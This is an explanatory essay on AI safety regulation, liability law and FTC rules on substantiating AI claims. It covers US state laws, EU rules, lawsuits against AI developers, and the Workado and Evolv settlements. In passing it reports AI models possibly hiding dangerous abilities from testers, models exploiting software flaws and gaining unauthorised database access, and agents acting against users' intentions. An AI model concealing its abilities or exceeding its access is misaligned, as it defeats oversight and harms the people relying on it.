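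New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report incidents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a similar ban in 2024. Both states' laws instead require developers to describe the dangers of their models. Illinois has added a requirement for annual audits, starting in 2028.

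| Regime | Who has the burden | What they must show | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Maker | Controlled trials show that the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its harms | The drug stays off the market |
| US nuclear licensing | Applicant | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | The plant gets no licence |
| Workplace chemicals after the Benzene case | Agency | A significant risk, more likely than not | The old limit stays |
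| Leaded petrol under *Ethyl* | Agency | A reasonable judgement that the additive endangers health | The agency may still act |
| EU code of practice | Developer | The risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The developer should not release the model, but no official has to approve it first |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state, if it alleges a violation | The developer failed to publish, report or follow its framework, or misled the public | The model stays on sale |

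### The case for making developers prove safety

Wasil and colleagues propose something closer to nuclear licensing. Regulators would name the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. Their evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

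The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* gives three main reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. The possible harm is far greater than the benefit of having AI a few years earlier. Tests may miss dangerous abilities, especially if a model hides them. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than independent evaluators, so they are better placed to produce the evidence. The last reason applies even if catastrophe is unlikely, and it is the same reason courts sometimes shift the burden to the side that holds the records.

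Critics reply that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so the rule would amount to a ban on developing AI. If regulators applied it less strictly, they might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce, or proof of a narrow property that had little to do with safety. A strict rule could also delay the more careful developers and let a less careful one, perhaps in another country, get ahead. Drug regulators have also caused deaths by delaying good medicines.

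The evidence supports the critics on the state of the science. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that researchers had no concrete answer to what would show safety beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus, and said that some emerging safety practices at AI companies may undermine established methods of managing risk.

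Such a rule could be hard to meet under the illustrative limits. If a reviewer sees a 1% chance that a developer's safety argument is wrong, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100, that doubt alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit for biological weapons. No current evaluation could remove that doubt. Wasil and colleagues also don't specify what period the limits cover. If each release carried a 1 in 100,000 risk, 50 independent releases would together carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

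Even so, whether the rule amounts to a ban depends on the standard of proof. Drug makers bear the burden of proof and still get hundreds of products approved, because the law requires thorough tests and a favourable balance of benefit and harm. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to run every reasonably applicable test, publish the detection rate on a positive control, and withhold the model if the results were poor or unclear. Many developers could meet that standard today.

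Tests cannot measure the rarest and worst harms, so a legislature has to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure or to forbid the models that might carry it. If that decision were treated as a matter of proof, the regulator would be making it while appearing only to assess the evidence.

### Whether to wait for evidence

People also disagree about how much evidence lawmakers need before they regulate at all. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill, he called for rules based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their abilities. The case for waiting is that a rule based on a wrong guess can last for years. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less.

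In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation, and they argue that a government that wants evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence. The second argument is better than the comparison with tobacco, since a request for evidence can be sincere. Developers hold most of the relevant data, and waiting will not make it public unless the law requires them to disclose it.

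SB 53 follows this approach. It lets companies choose how to manage risk, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The argument that the dangers are hypothetical is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than it was in 2024, but those incidents don't show how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon.

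One weakness of disclosure is that a company can openly publish a poor safety framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Disclosure also produces little evidence if each developer tests differently. A state that wants to learn from the reports should at least require a few common tests and a record of how many prompts, attempts and testers each test involved.

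### Graduated proposals

Some proposals require more from developers as the danger grows, instead of choosing between disclosure and full proof. ARI would begin with a federal minimum standard for every framework. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Only the government could decide the second question. Doubt would count against the developer, because if the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved it.

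ARI would let senior officials stop a model at once in an emergency that the standards did not foresee. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. Here the burden is on the government, which makes sense because an emergency order can shut down a company's main product before the company can give its side. But "substantial evidence" could mean very different things to a drug regulator and to a judge reviewing an agency, so the law would need to define it.

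Anthropic's chief executive outlined a proposed law at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause and argues that good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace across the industry. Under the proposal, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or licensed testers would have to examine frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow a defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

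That safeguard addresses a current problem. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. Developers therefore don't know what standard they have to meet, and the public can't tell whether it is too low.

Amodei's wording leaves the burden of proof unclear. If the government may block a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk, officials would probably have to show the risk, as OSHA had to with benzene. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers in October suggests that the company prefers this arrangement. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would also have to be imminent,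 as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports. Critics accused the company of setting an acceptable body count. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define which risks a developer must describe, but the draft would use them to limit when the government could act. The word "imminent" would also exclude many dangers that officials could still prevent easily.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's founders want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the idea as a starting point for shared standards. The proposal would be stricter than Amodei's rule if the thresholds came early enough and someone outside the company judged the proof.

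Amodei also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help build the next one. The rule would apply without anyone having to prove anything, so it would be easy to enforce when evidence is poor. The wait would help only if evaluators used it to run tests that could lead to a longer delay. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models.

By early December, Congress had not enacted any of these ideas. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

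### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

ARI's plan would place no duties on most start-ups. It would cover only developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. For them, an outside audit at the lowest assurance level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, at most 0.6% of that spending. But the plan would also exempt developers that train only smaller models. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned about those models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

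Capture can also happen without burdening small companies, if large companies write the standards that they themselves must meet. Some people who want regulation worry about this. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects Trump's view that no rules are needed but warns against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. The danger is real because so few experts work outside such companies. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

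The companies' support for regulation is therefore weak evidence for or against a particular rule. A better test is whether the rule could force a company that backs it to withdraw a profitable model on evidence the company disputes. Amodei's blocking power could do that, depending on who has the burden of proof. The October draft would rarely force such a withdrawal.

### The 520 prompts under two regimes

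Suppose the developer with 520 clean answers has signed the EU code and also falls under SB 53. The code requires it to assess the risk of chemical weapons, so it would have set a maximum acceptable risk before testing. If that maximum is a 1% harm rate, its 95% upper limit of 0.574% is low enough. But the code also requires a safety margin. If the developer decided that the upper limit must be no more than half the maximum, or 0.5%, it would need 598 clean answers, 78 more than it has.

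However many prompts the developer tested, it would still have to explain in the model report why a 1% rate is acceptable when an attacker can ask hundreds of times. It would need evidence that its testers tried as hard as an attacker would, and usually an independent evaluator's results. It would also have to describe what would undermine its conclusion, such as a jailbreak that works on most prompts. If it could not tell whether the risk was acceptable, it should not release the model. The AI Office might disagree with a conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but probably only after the release.

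Under SB 53 the developer could release the model and publish what it found. The sentence "None of our 520 prompts produced a harmful answer" would be lawful if true, unless the developer left out something that made it misleading, such as a second round of tests in which reworded prompts succeeded. It would be riskier to publish the broader claim that "The model does not give instructions for chemical weapons." To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that this claim was about catastrophic risk and was materially false or misleading, and a single transcript with working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon might be enough to do so. The developer could argue that it spoke in good faith, but it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable if its own staff had calculated that one answer in 174 might be harmful.

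The developer could avoid that trouble by writing that it had tested 520 prompts, found no harmful answers and did not know how the model would respond to other prompts. It could then keep selling the model in California, but the same statement alone would not justify the release in its EU model report.

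## What safety evidence has to show in a lawsuit

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still have to compensate someone its model injures. The injured person would sue under tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, and would have to connect the developer's conduct or product to their particular injury. A figure for the model's average behaviour therefore rarely settles the case.

### Negligence and defective products

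In the United States, a claimant who alleges negligence must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the claimant suffered damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes the duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never used its product.

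Holding a developer responsible is harder when a user commits a crime, because courts may treat the crime as an intervening cause, which frees the developer from liability if nobody could have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developers' own warnings about misuse make it easier to call misuse foreseeable, but they note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. A Florida federal court faces this issue in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A test showing that the model sometimes helps with violence would be relevant to what OpenAI could foresee in general, but not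 to whether it could have identified this user.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. The defect may be in the design, in a manufacturing error that made one item differ from the design, or in a missing warning. To judge a design, courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, or whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. California, where many of the ChatGPT cases are pending, is unusually favourable to claimants because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

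All this applies only if the AI system counts as a product. Developers can argue that software they host and constantly update is a service, and American courts have not settled the question.

### A skipped precaution in dollars

Reasonable care doesn't require every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L:

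B < P × L

Here, L is a sum of money, not the ratio used for release decisions. Only the injuries that the precaution would prevent count.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes helps patients stop taking prescription drugs without telling their doctors. This leads to five serious injuries a year, with an average loss of $1 million each. The developer could run a filter for $2 million a year but decides not to. The filter would also block some sound advice, which might cost patients another $1.5 million a year.

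| Share of injuries the filter would prevent | Loss avoided | Skipping it, if blocked advice costs nothing | Skipping it, if blocked advice costs $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.5 million | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| 60% | $3 million | Negligent | Reasonable |
| 80% | $4 million | Negligent | Negligent |

The filter is worth its cost if it prevents more than 40% of the injuries, or more than 70% if the value of the advice it blocks is also counted. An evaluation could therefore decide the case. If a prototype caught 30 of 50 dangerous conversations in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 46% to 72%. That range is entirely above 40% but almost entirely below 70%, so the two sides would argue mainly about the value of the blocked advice.

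Juries seldom see calculations like these. Judges usually ask them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and Hand later conceded that the quantities in his formula can rarely be measured. A developer can still use the formula to record why it left out a precaution, and that record is better evidence than an explanation it constructs after someone is hurt.

### Whether the system could cause the harm, and whether it did

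Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a system can cause a certain kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused the claimant's injury). Evaluations are mostly evidence of general causation. If red teamers get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, they show that it can give such advice, but not that the claimant received any or acted on it.

The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Doctors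 know that stopping a seizure drug can bring on seizures, so general causation may be easier to prove than specific causation. To prove specific causation, the parents would have to show that stopping the drug contributed to her death and that she would not have stopped it in the same way without the chatbot.

Specific causation can also fail because of what a user did. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Tesla's Autopilot. Even if Autopilot had a dangerous flaw, this finding suggests that the flaw did not cause the crash. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of damages trials but lets the parties use its investigators' factual records, so a claimant's lawyer would have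 to answer the underlying facts but not the finding itself.

Some courts let claimants use statistics to connect the two kinds of causation. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened otherwise is

(R − 1) ÷ R.

Suppose 3% of patients stop their medicine after using a chatbot, compared with 2% of similar patients who use a version with a warning. The risk ratio, R, is then 1.5, so by the formula (R − 1)/R, a third of those who stopped did so because the warning was missing. A preponderance of the evidence requires more than 50%, so this statistic is not enough by itself. R would have to be above 2. In Zhang's trial of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, so by the same formula about 76% of their correct answers depended on the AI.

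Claimants against AI developers often have a log of the whole exchange with the model, whereas people exposed to a chemical have no such record. An expert could rerun the conversation on the same model with a proposed filter switched on, to see whether the filter would have stopped it. This works only if the developer has kept that version of the model. Other victims will never be able to produce such evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password a thief steals with a model's help, and who may never learn that AI was involved.

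### Why meeting a standard is not a complete defence

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning. Many tugs had no radio at the time, so the owners could say they had followed common practice, but Judge Hand held them negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find the whole industry careless.

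Courts still reason this way. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) collected 107 cases that discussed industry standards, on products ranging from ladders to cars. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely found failure to comply enough on its own to establish liability.

How much a standard counts as evidence depends on what a party uses it to prove. A Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry had known in 1974. But a federal appeals court let claimants use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible when the product was made. A testing standard published in 2027 might show that a developer could have run a better test in 2026, without proving that anyone thought it necessary at the time.

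The rules also differ by state. In strict liability claims over a product's design, Pennsylvania excludes evidence that the product met industry standards, because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. California admits evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what an alternative design would cost. Legislatures can give compliance more weight, and Michigan once protected the makers of federally approved drugs from almost all such claims.

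The survey is a rough guide. It covers only reported decisions, and ChatGPT drafted the analysis of them, which the authors then revised. At least one footnote merges two unrelated cases. The main conclusion matches long-settled law, but a lawyer should check any case before relying on it.

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones, because an industry's custom is persuasive mainly when it reflects long experience with accidents. The best-known AI standards also describe how a company should manage risk, not how its model should behave. A certificate shows that the developer had a process, but a claimant can reply that the process ignored the danger that hurt them. Courts may also treat a developer's departure from its own safety policies as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. Claimants can compare the framework a developer publishes under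 SB 53 with what the developer did.

### Evidence of care and evidence of knowledge

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. A developer may have to hand over its test plans, raw results and internal messages. These can show that it looked for a danger and fixed it, or that it found the danger and released the model anyway. Evidence that it released the model despite a known danger supports a claim that it should have warned users. Such evidence can also support punitive damages, which punish a defendant for conduct such as consciously disregarding a risk.

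These records are valuable enough that parties fight over them in court. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a Florida family whose daughter died in a Tesla has asked a court to decide the case against the company as a penalty, saying it repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Plaintiffs can also cite a company's voluntary disclosures in a complaint. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that state attorneys general suing OpenAI over agents that act against users' intentions cite the company's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

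Choosing not to test gives a developer a poor defence if testing would have revealed the danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Under the Hand formula, a cheap test that would probably have prevented an injury is a precaution the developer should have taken.

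*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that documented good governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. These are opinions about another industry, so they are only modest evidence about AI.

The worry is more justified for rare failures. A red team may record thousands of strange answers, and a claimant's lawyer needs only one that resembles the injury. American courts have generally been reluctant to protect a company's criticism of itself from discovery. In response, developers might have lawyers commission sensitive tests to keep the reports confidential, but this would also hide them from outside safety researchers. Under federal evidence rules, a claimant cannot use a safety improvement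 made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, but may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the developer disputes that. A developer can therefore fix a flaw quickly without admitting fault, though many courts would still allow evidence from the investigation that found it.

### Findings, settlements and allegations

The most important jury finding so far came in August 2025, when a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida on the company. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

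McGee had also pressed the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The jury evidently thought that a driver's mistake and the car's design could both have caused the crash. Tesla had won an earlier case in California over a crash that killed the car's owner, Micah Lee. The jury in that case found in 2023 that Autopilot had no manufacturing defect.

According to Hurwitz and Lu, the judge in *Benavides* also let Tesla cite SAE J3016, an engineering standard that classifies driving automation, to show that its system required constant supervision. The claimants had argued that this was unfairly prejudicial. After hearing about the standard, the jury still found Tesla partly responsible.

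In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is pending. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot engaged. The terms of that settlement are confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

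The best-known chatbot case also ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let her main claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death, and the judge never ruled on how an expert could prove such a defect.

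*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants to compete with its other creditors, so they may recover little money even with conclusive evidence of a defect.

The claims against OpenAI remain allegations. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026: eight from states, four from individuals and a proposed class action about children's data. A California court is handling many of the earlier private suits together. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the claimants, says one of the new suits accuses OpenAI of negligence leading to the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which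 a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. These suits make it more likely that a court will have to rule on expert evidence about a chatbot's design, though their number is not evidence that any of them is right.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under a directive from 1985. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of personal data files.

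A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The directive also creates several presumptions.

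| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use causes the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
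| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the point is likely | The product is defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI, especially in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced. It is unclear how far the presumption about safety rules applies to AI models. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and a court would have to decide whether the duty to evaluate general-purpose models is a rule the presumption covers.

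Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The benchmark is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. A developer that keeps updating its model keeps control of it, so it has to keep up with new testing methods. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

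A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, partly through a presumption that a developer's or user's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission abandoned it in 2025. Claims based on fault, including those for discrimination or purely financial loss, therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

### The 520 prompts after an injury

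Suppose the developer releases its model, and some months later a man rewords a request the model had refused, gets instructions for making a toxic gas, and injures a commuter with the gas. The commuter sues.

In an American negligence case, the 520 clean answers show that the developer took some care, but also that it foresaw this kind of misuse, which helps the commuter establish a duty. The harmful answer does not prove that the test was dishonest or incompetent, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass more often than not. The parties would dispute whether the developer should have tested more.

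Suppose a further 3,000 reworded prompts would have cost $30,000. Before release, there was a 5% chance that they would expose a flaw, and any such flaw, left in place, had a 1% chance of leading to an attack costing $200 million. The extra test would have avoided an expected loss of

0.05 × 0.01 × $200 million = $100,000,

so skipping it was negligent. If the chance of finding a flaw was only 1%, the expected saving was $20,000 and skipping the test was reasonable.

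The commuter must also show that the extra test would probably have found this flaw. If the flaw produced a harmful answer to one reworded prompt in 1,000, the extra prompts would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. If it affected one in 10,000, the chance would have been only 26%. In that case the developer could win even if it was negligent, because the skipped test would probably have missed the flaw.

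The commuter might do better with a product liability claim in California, if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product. The commuter would have to prove that the design caused the injury, and the developer would then have to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The 520 answers would be little help with that, because they don't show what a stronger filter would have cost or how many useful answers it would have blocked.

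Under the EU directive, the commuter could use the man's chat log to make the claim plausible, then ask for the test records. If the developer refused a court order to produce them, the court would presume a defect. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had also caused the injury. The developer could not base a state-of-the-art defence on the $30,000 cost of testing, because that defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw. The defence would be hard to make here because one man found the flaw by rewording a prompt.

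## What must stand behind claims made to customers and investors

Under American law, customers and investors can have a case against a developer if a misleading statement led them to buy its product or shares, even if its model injures nobody. A company generally needs evidence for its claims before it advertises a product. When it sells shares, it must not mislead buyers about anything important to their decision.

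### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of its founding statute, which bans deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) said companies need a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasoned that a company making an objective claim implies that it has grounds for the claim, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none.

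A company without a reasonable basis for its claim breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, as *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early law review article, points out. Suppose a developer advertises on Monday that its model resists jailbreaks but doesn't test it until Friday. Even a perfect result would not undo the violation. The FTC may consider the later test only when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, or how broad an order to seek.

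If the case goes to trial, the company must identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC must show that this evidence was inadequate. A competitor that sues over false advertising usually has a harder task, because it must prove the claim is false. But if the advertisement cites tests, the competitor can win by showing the tests do not support the claim.

### How much evidence is enough

The FTC uses six factors to decide how much evidence a company needs to support a claim. They are known as the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 case about a sunburn ointment. The second column applies them to the claim that a chatbot will not help anyone make chemical weapons.

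| Factor | Applied to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Customers cannot safely check it themselves |
| Product | Anyone can use it, for almost any purpose |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Possibly many deaths; business customers may also leave out filters of their own |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Customers can choose a safer product |
| Cost of the evidence | Low for more prompts, high for laboratory trials |
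| What experts consider reasonable | Unsettled for rare harms |

The third and fourth factors resemble the two losses in Kaplan's formula, although the FTC puts no numbers on them. The fifth has no counterpart in the formula. Under it, the FTC can excuse an advertiser from a study it cannot afford, but a release board should not treat a weak test as stronger because a better one would have cost too much.

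The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* notes that health and safety claims generally need more support than others. The FTC usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for these claims, meaning research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts accept as accurate. The evidence required depends on the claim. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency demand a randomised trial before a company claimed that pomegranate juice treats or prevents disease, but rejected a blanket demand for two. Experts still disagree about methods for AI safety, so a developer could not be sure in advance that its evidence would qualify.

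### How the wording changes the duty

A company that cites a particular kind of evidence must have that evidence. If it cites none, it needs whatever the six factors require.

| Wording | What a customer would probably understand | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Tests prove that it refuses weapons requests" | Sound tests support the whole claim | Those tests, with results that apply to weapons requests in general |
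| "98% accurate" | It will be right 98% of the time on my material | A test on the kind of material customers submit |
| "Safer than our last model" | The new model did better in a fair comparison | Tests of both models under the same conditions |
| "Independently validated" | An outsider ran the test and reported it freely | A test and report that the company did not shape |
| "Designed with safety in mind" | The company thought about safety | Records of that work |

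On its own, the last phrase is close to puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable customer to treat as fact. But the FTC considers the whole advertisement. Next to a photograph of a child and a list of parental controls, the same words could imply that the chatbot is safe for children. The company would then need evidence that it is, even if it had not meant to imply this.

### An AI detector tested on the wrong text

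Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, undergraduates in Norway built the model behind the tool for a thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text. They had also published results for non-academic text, which was what most of Workado's customers submitted. On a mixture of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI texts. Workado ran no tests of its own. It advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on ChatGPT output.

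The FTC compared the tool to a coin toss. That is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught, but a coin would also flag half of all human writing. If the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from that test, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts and was about 13 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. The tool may have been useful, but Workado had no evidence for the number it advertised.

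Workado settled in 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the order requires the company's evidence for future claims to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed terms also required Workado to post a description of the evidence on its website within one day of making a claim. AI safety claims would be easier to check if every developer did this. The case is also a warning to companies that build on someone else's model, since a refusal rate in the original developer's system card may not apply to their product and customers.

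### A weapons scanner with two settings

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

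Evolv could have made each claim look good at some setting, but customers needed both claims to hold at the same setting. AI safeguards involve the same trade-off. A developer that advertises that its filter stops nearly all dangerous requests and rarely blocks legitimate ones should measure both rates on the version it sells.

The second charge concerned a favourable report from a sports security centre, which Evolv had described as "fully independent". In his *Concurring Statement*, Ferguson (2024), then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, recounts the allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A developer that cites an outside evaluation in its advertising should disclose any part it played in designing the evaluation or editing the report.

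Evolv settled without a trial. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from misrepresenting its test results, among other things. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts but did not have to pay anything. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC cannot recover money for past deception through the kind of court action it used here, so a first exaggeration may cost a company little.

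### The FTC's position in 2026

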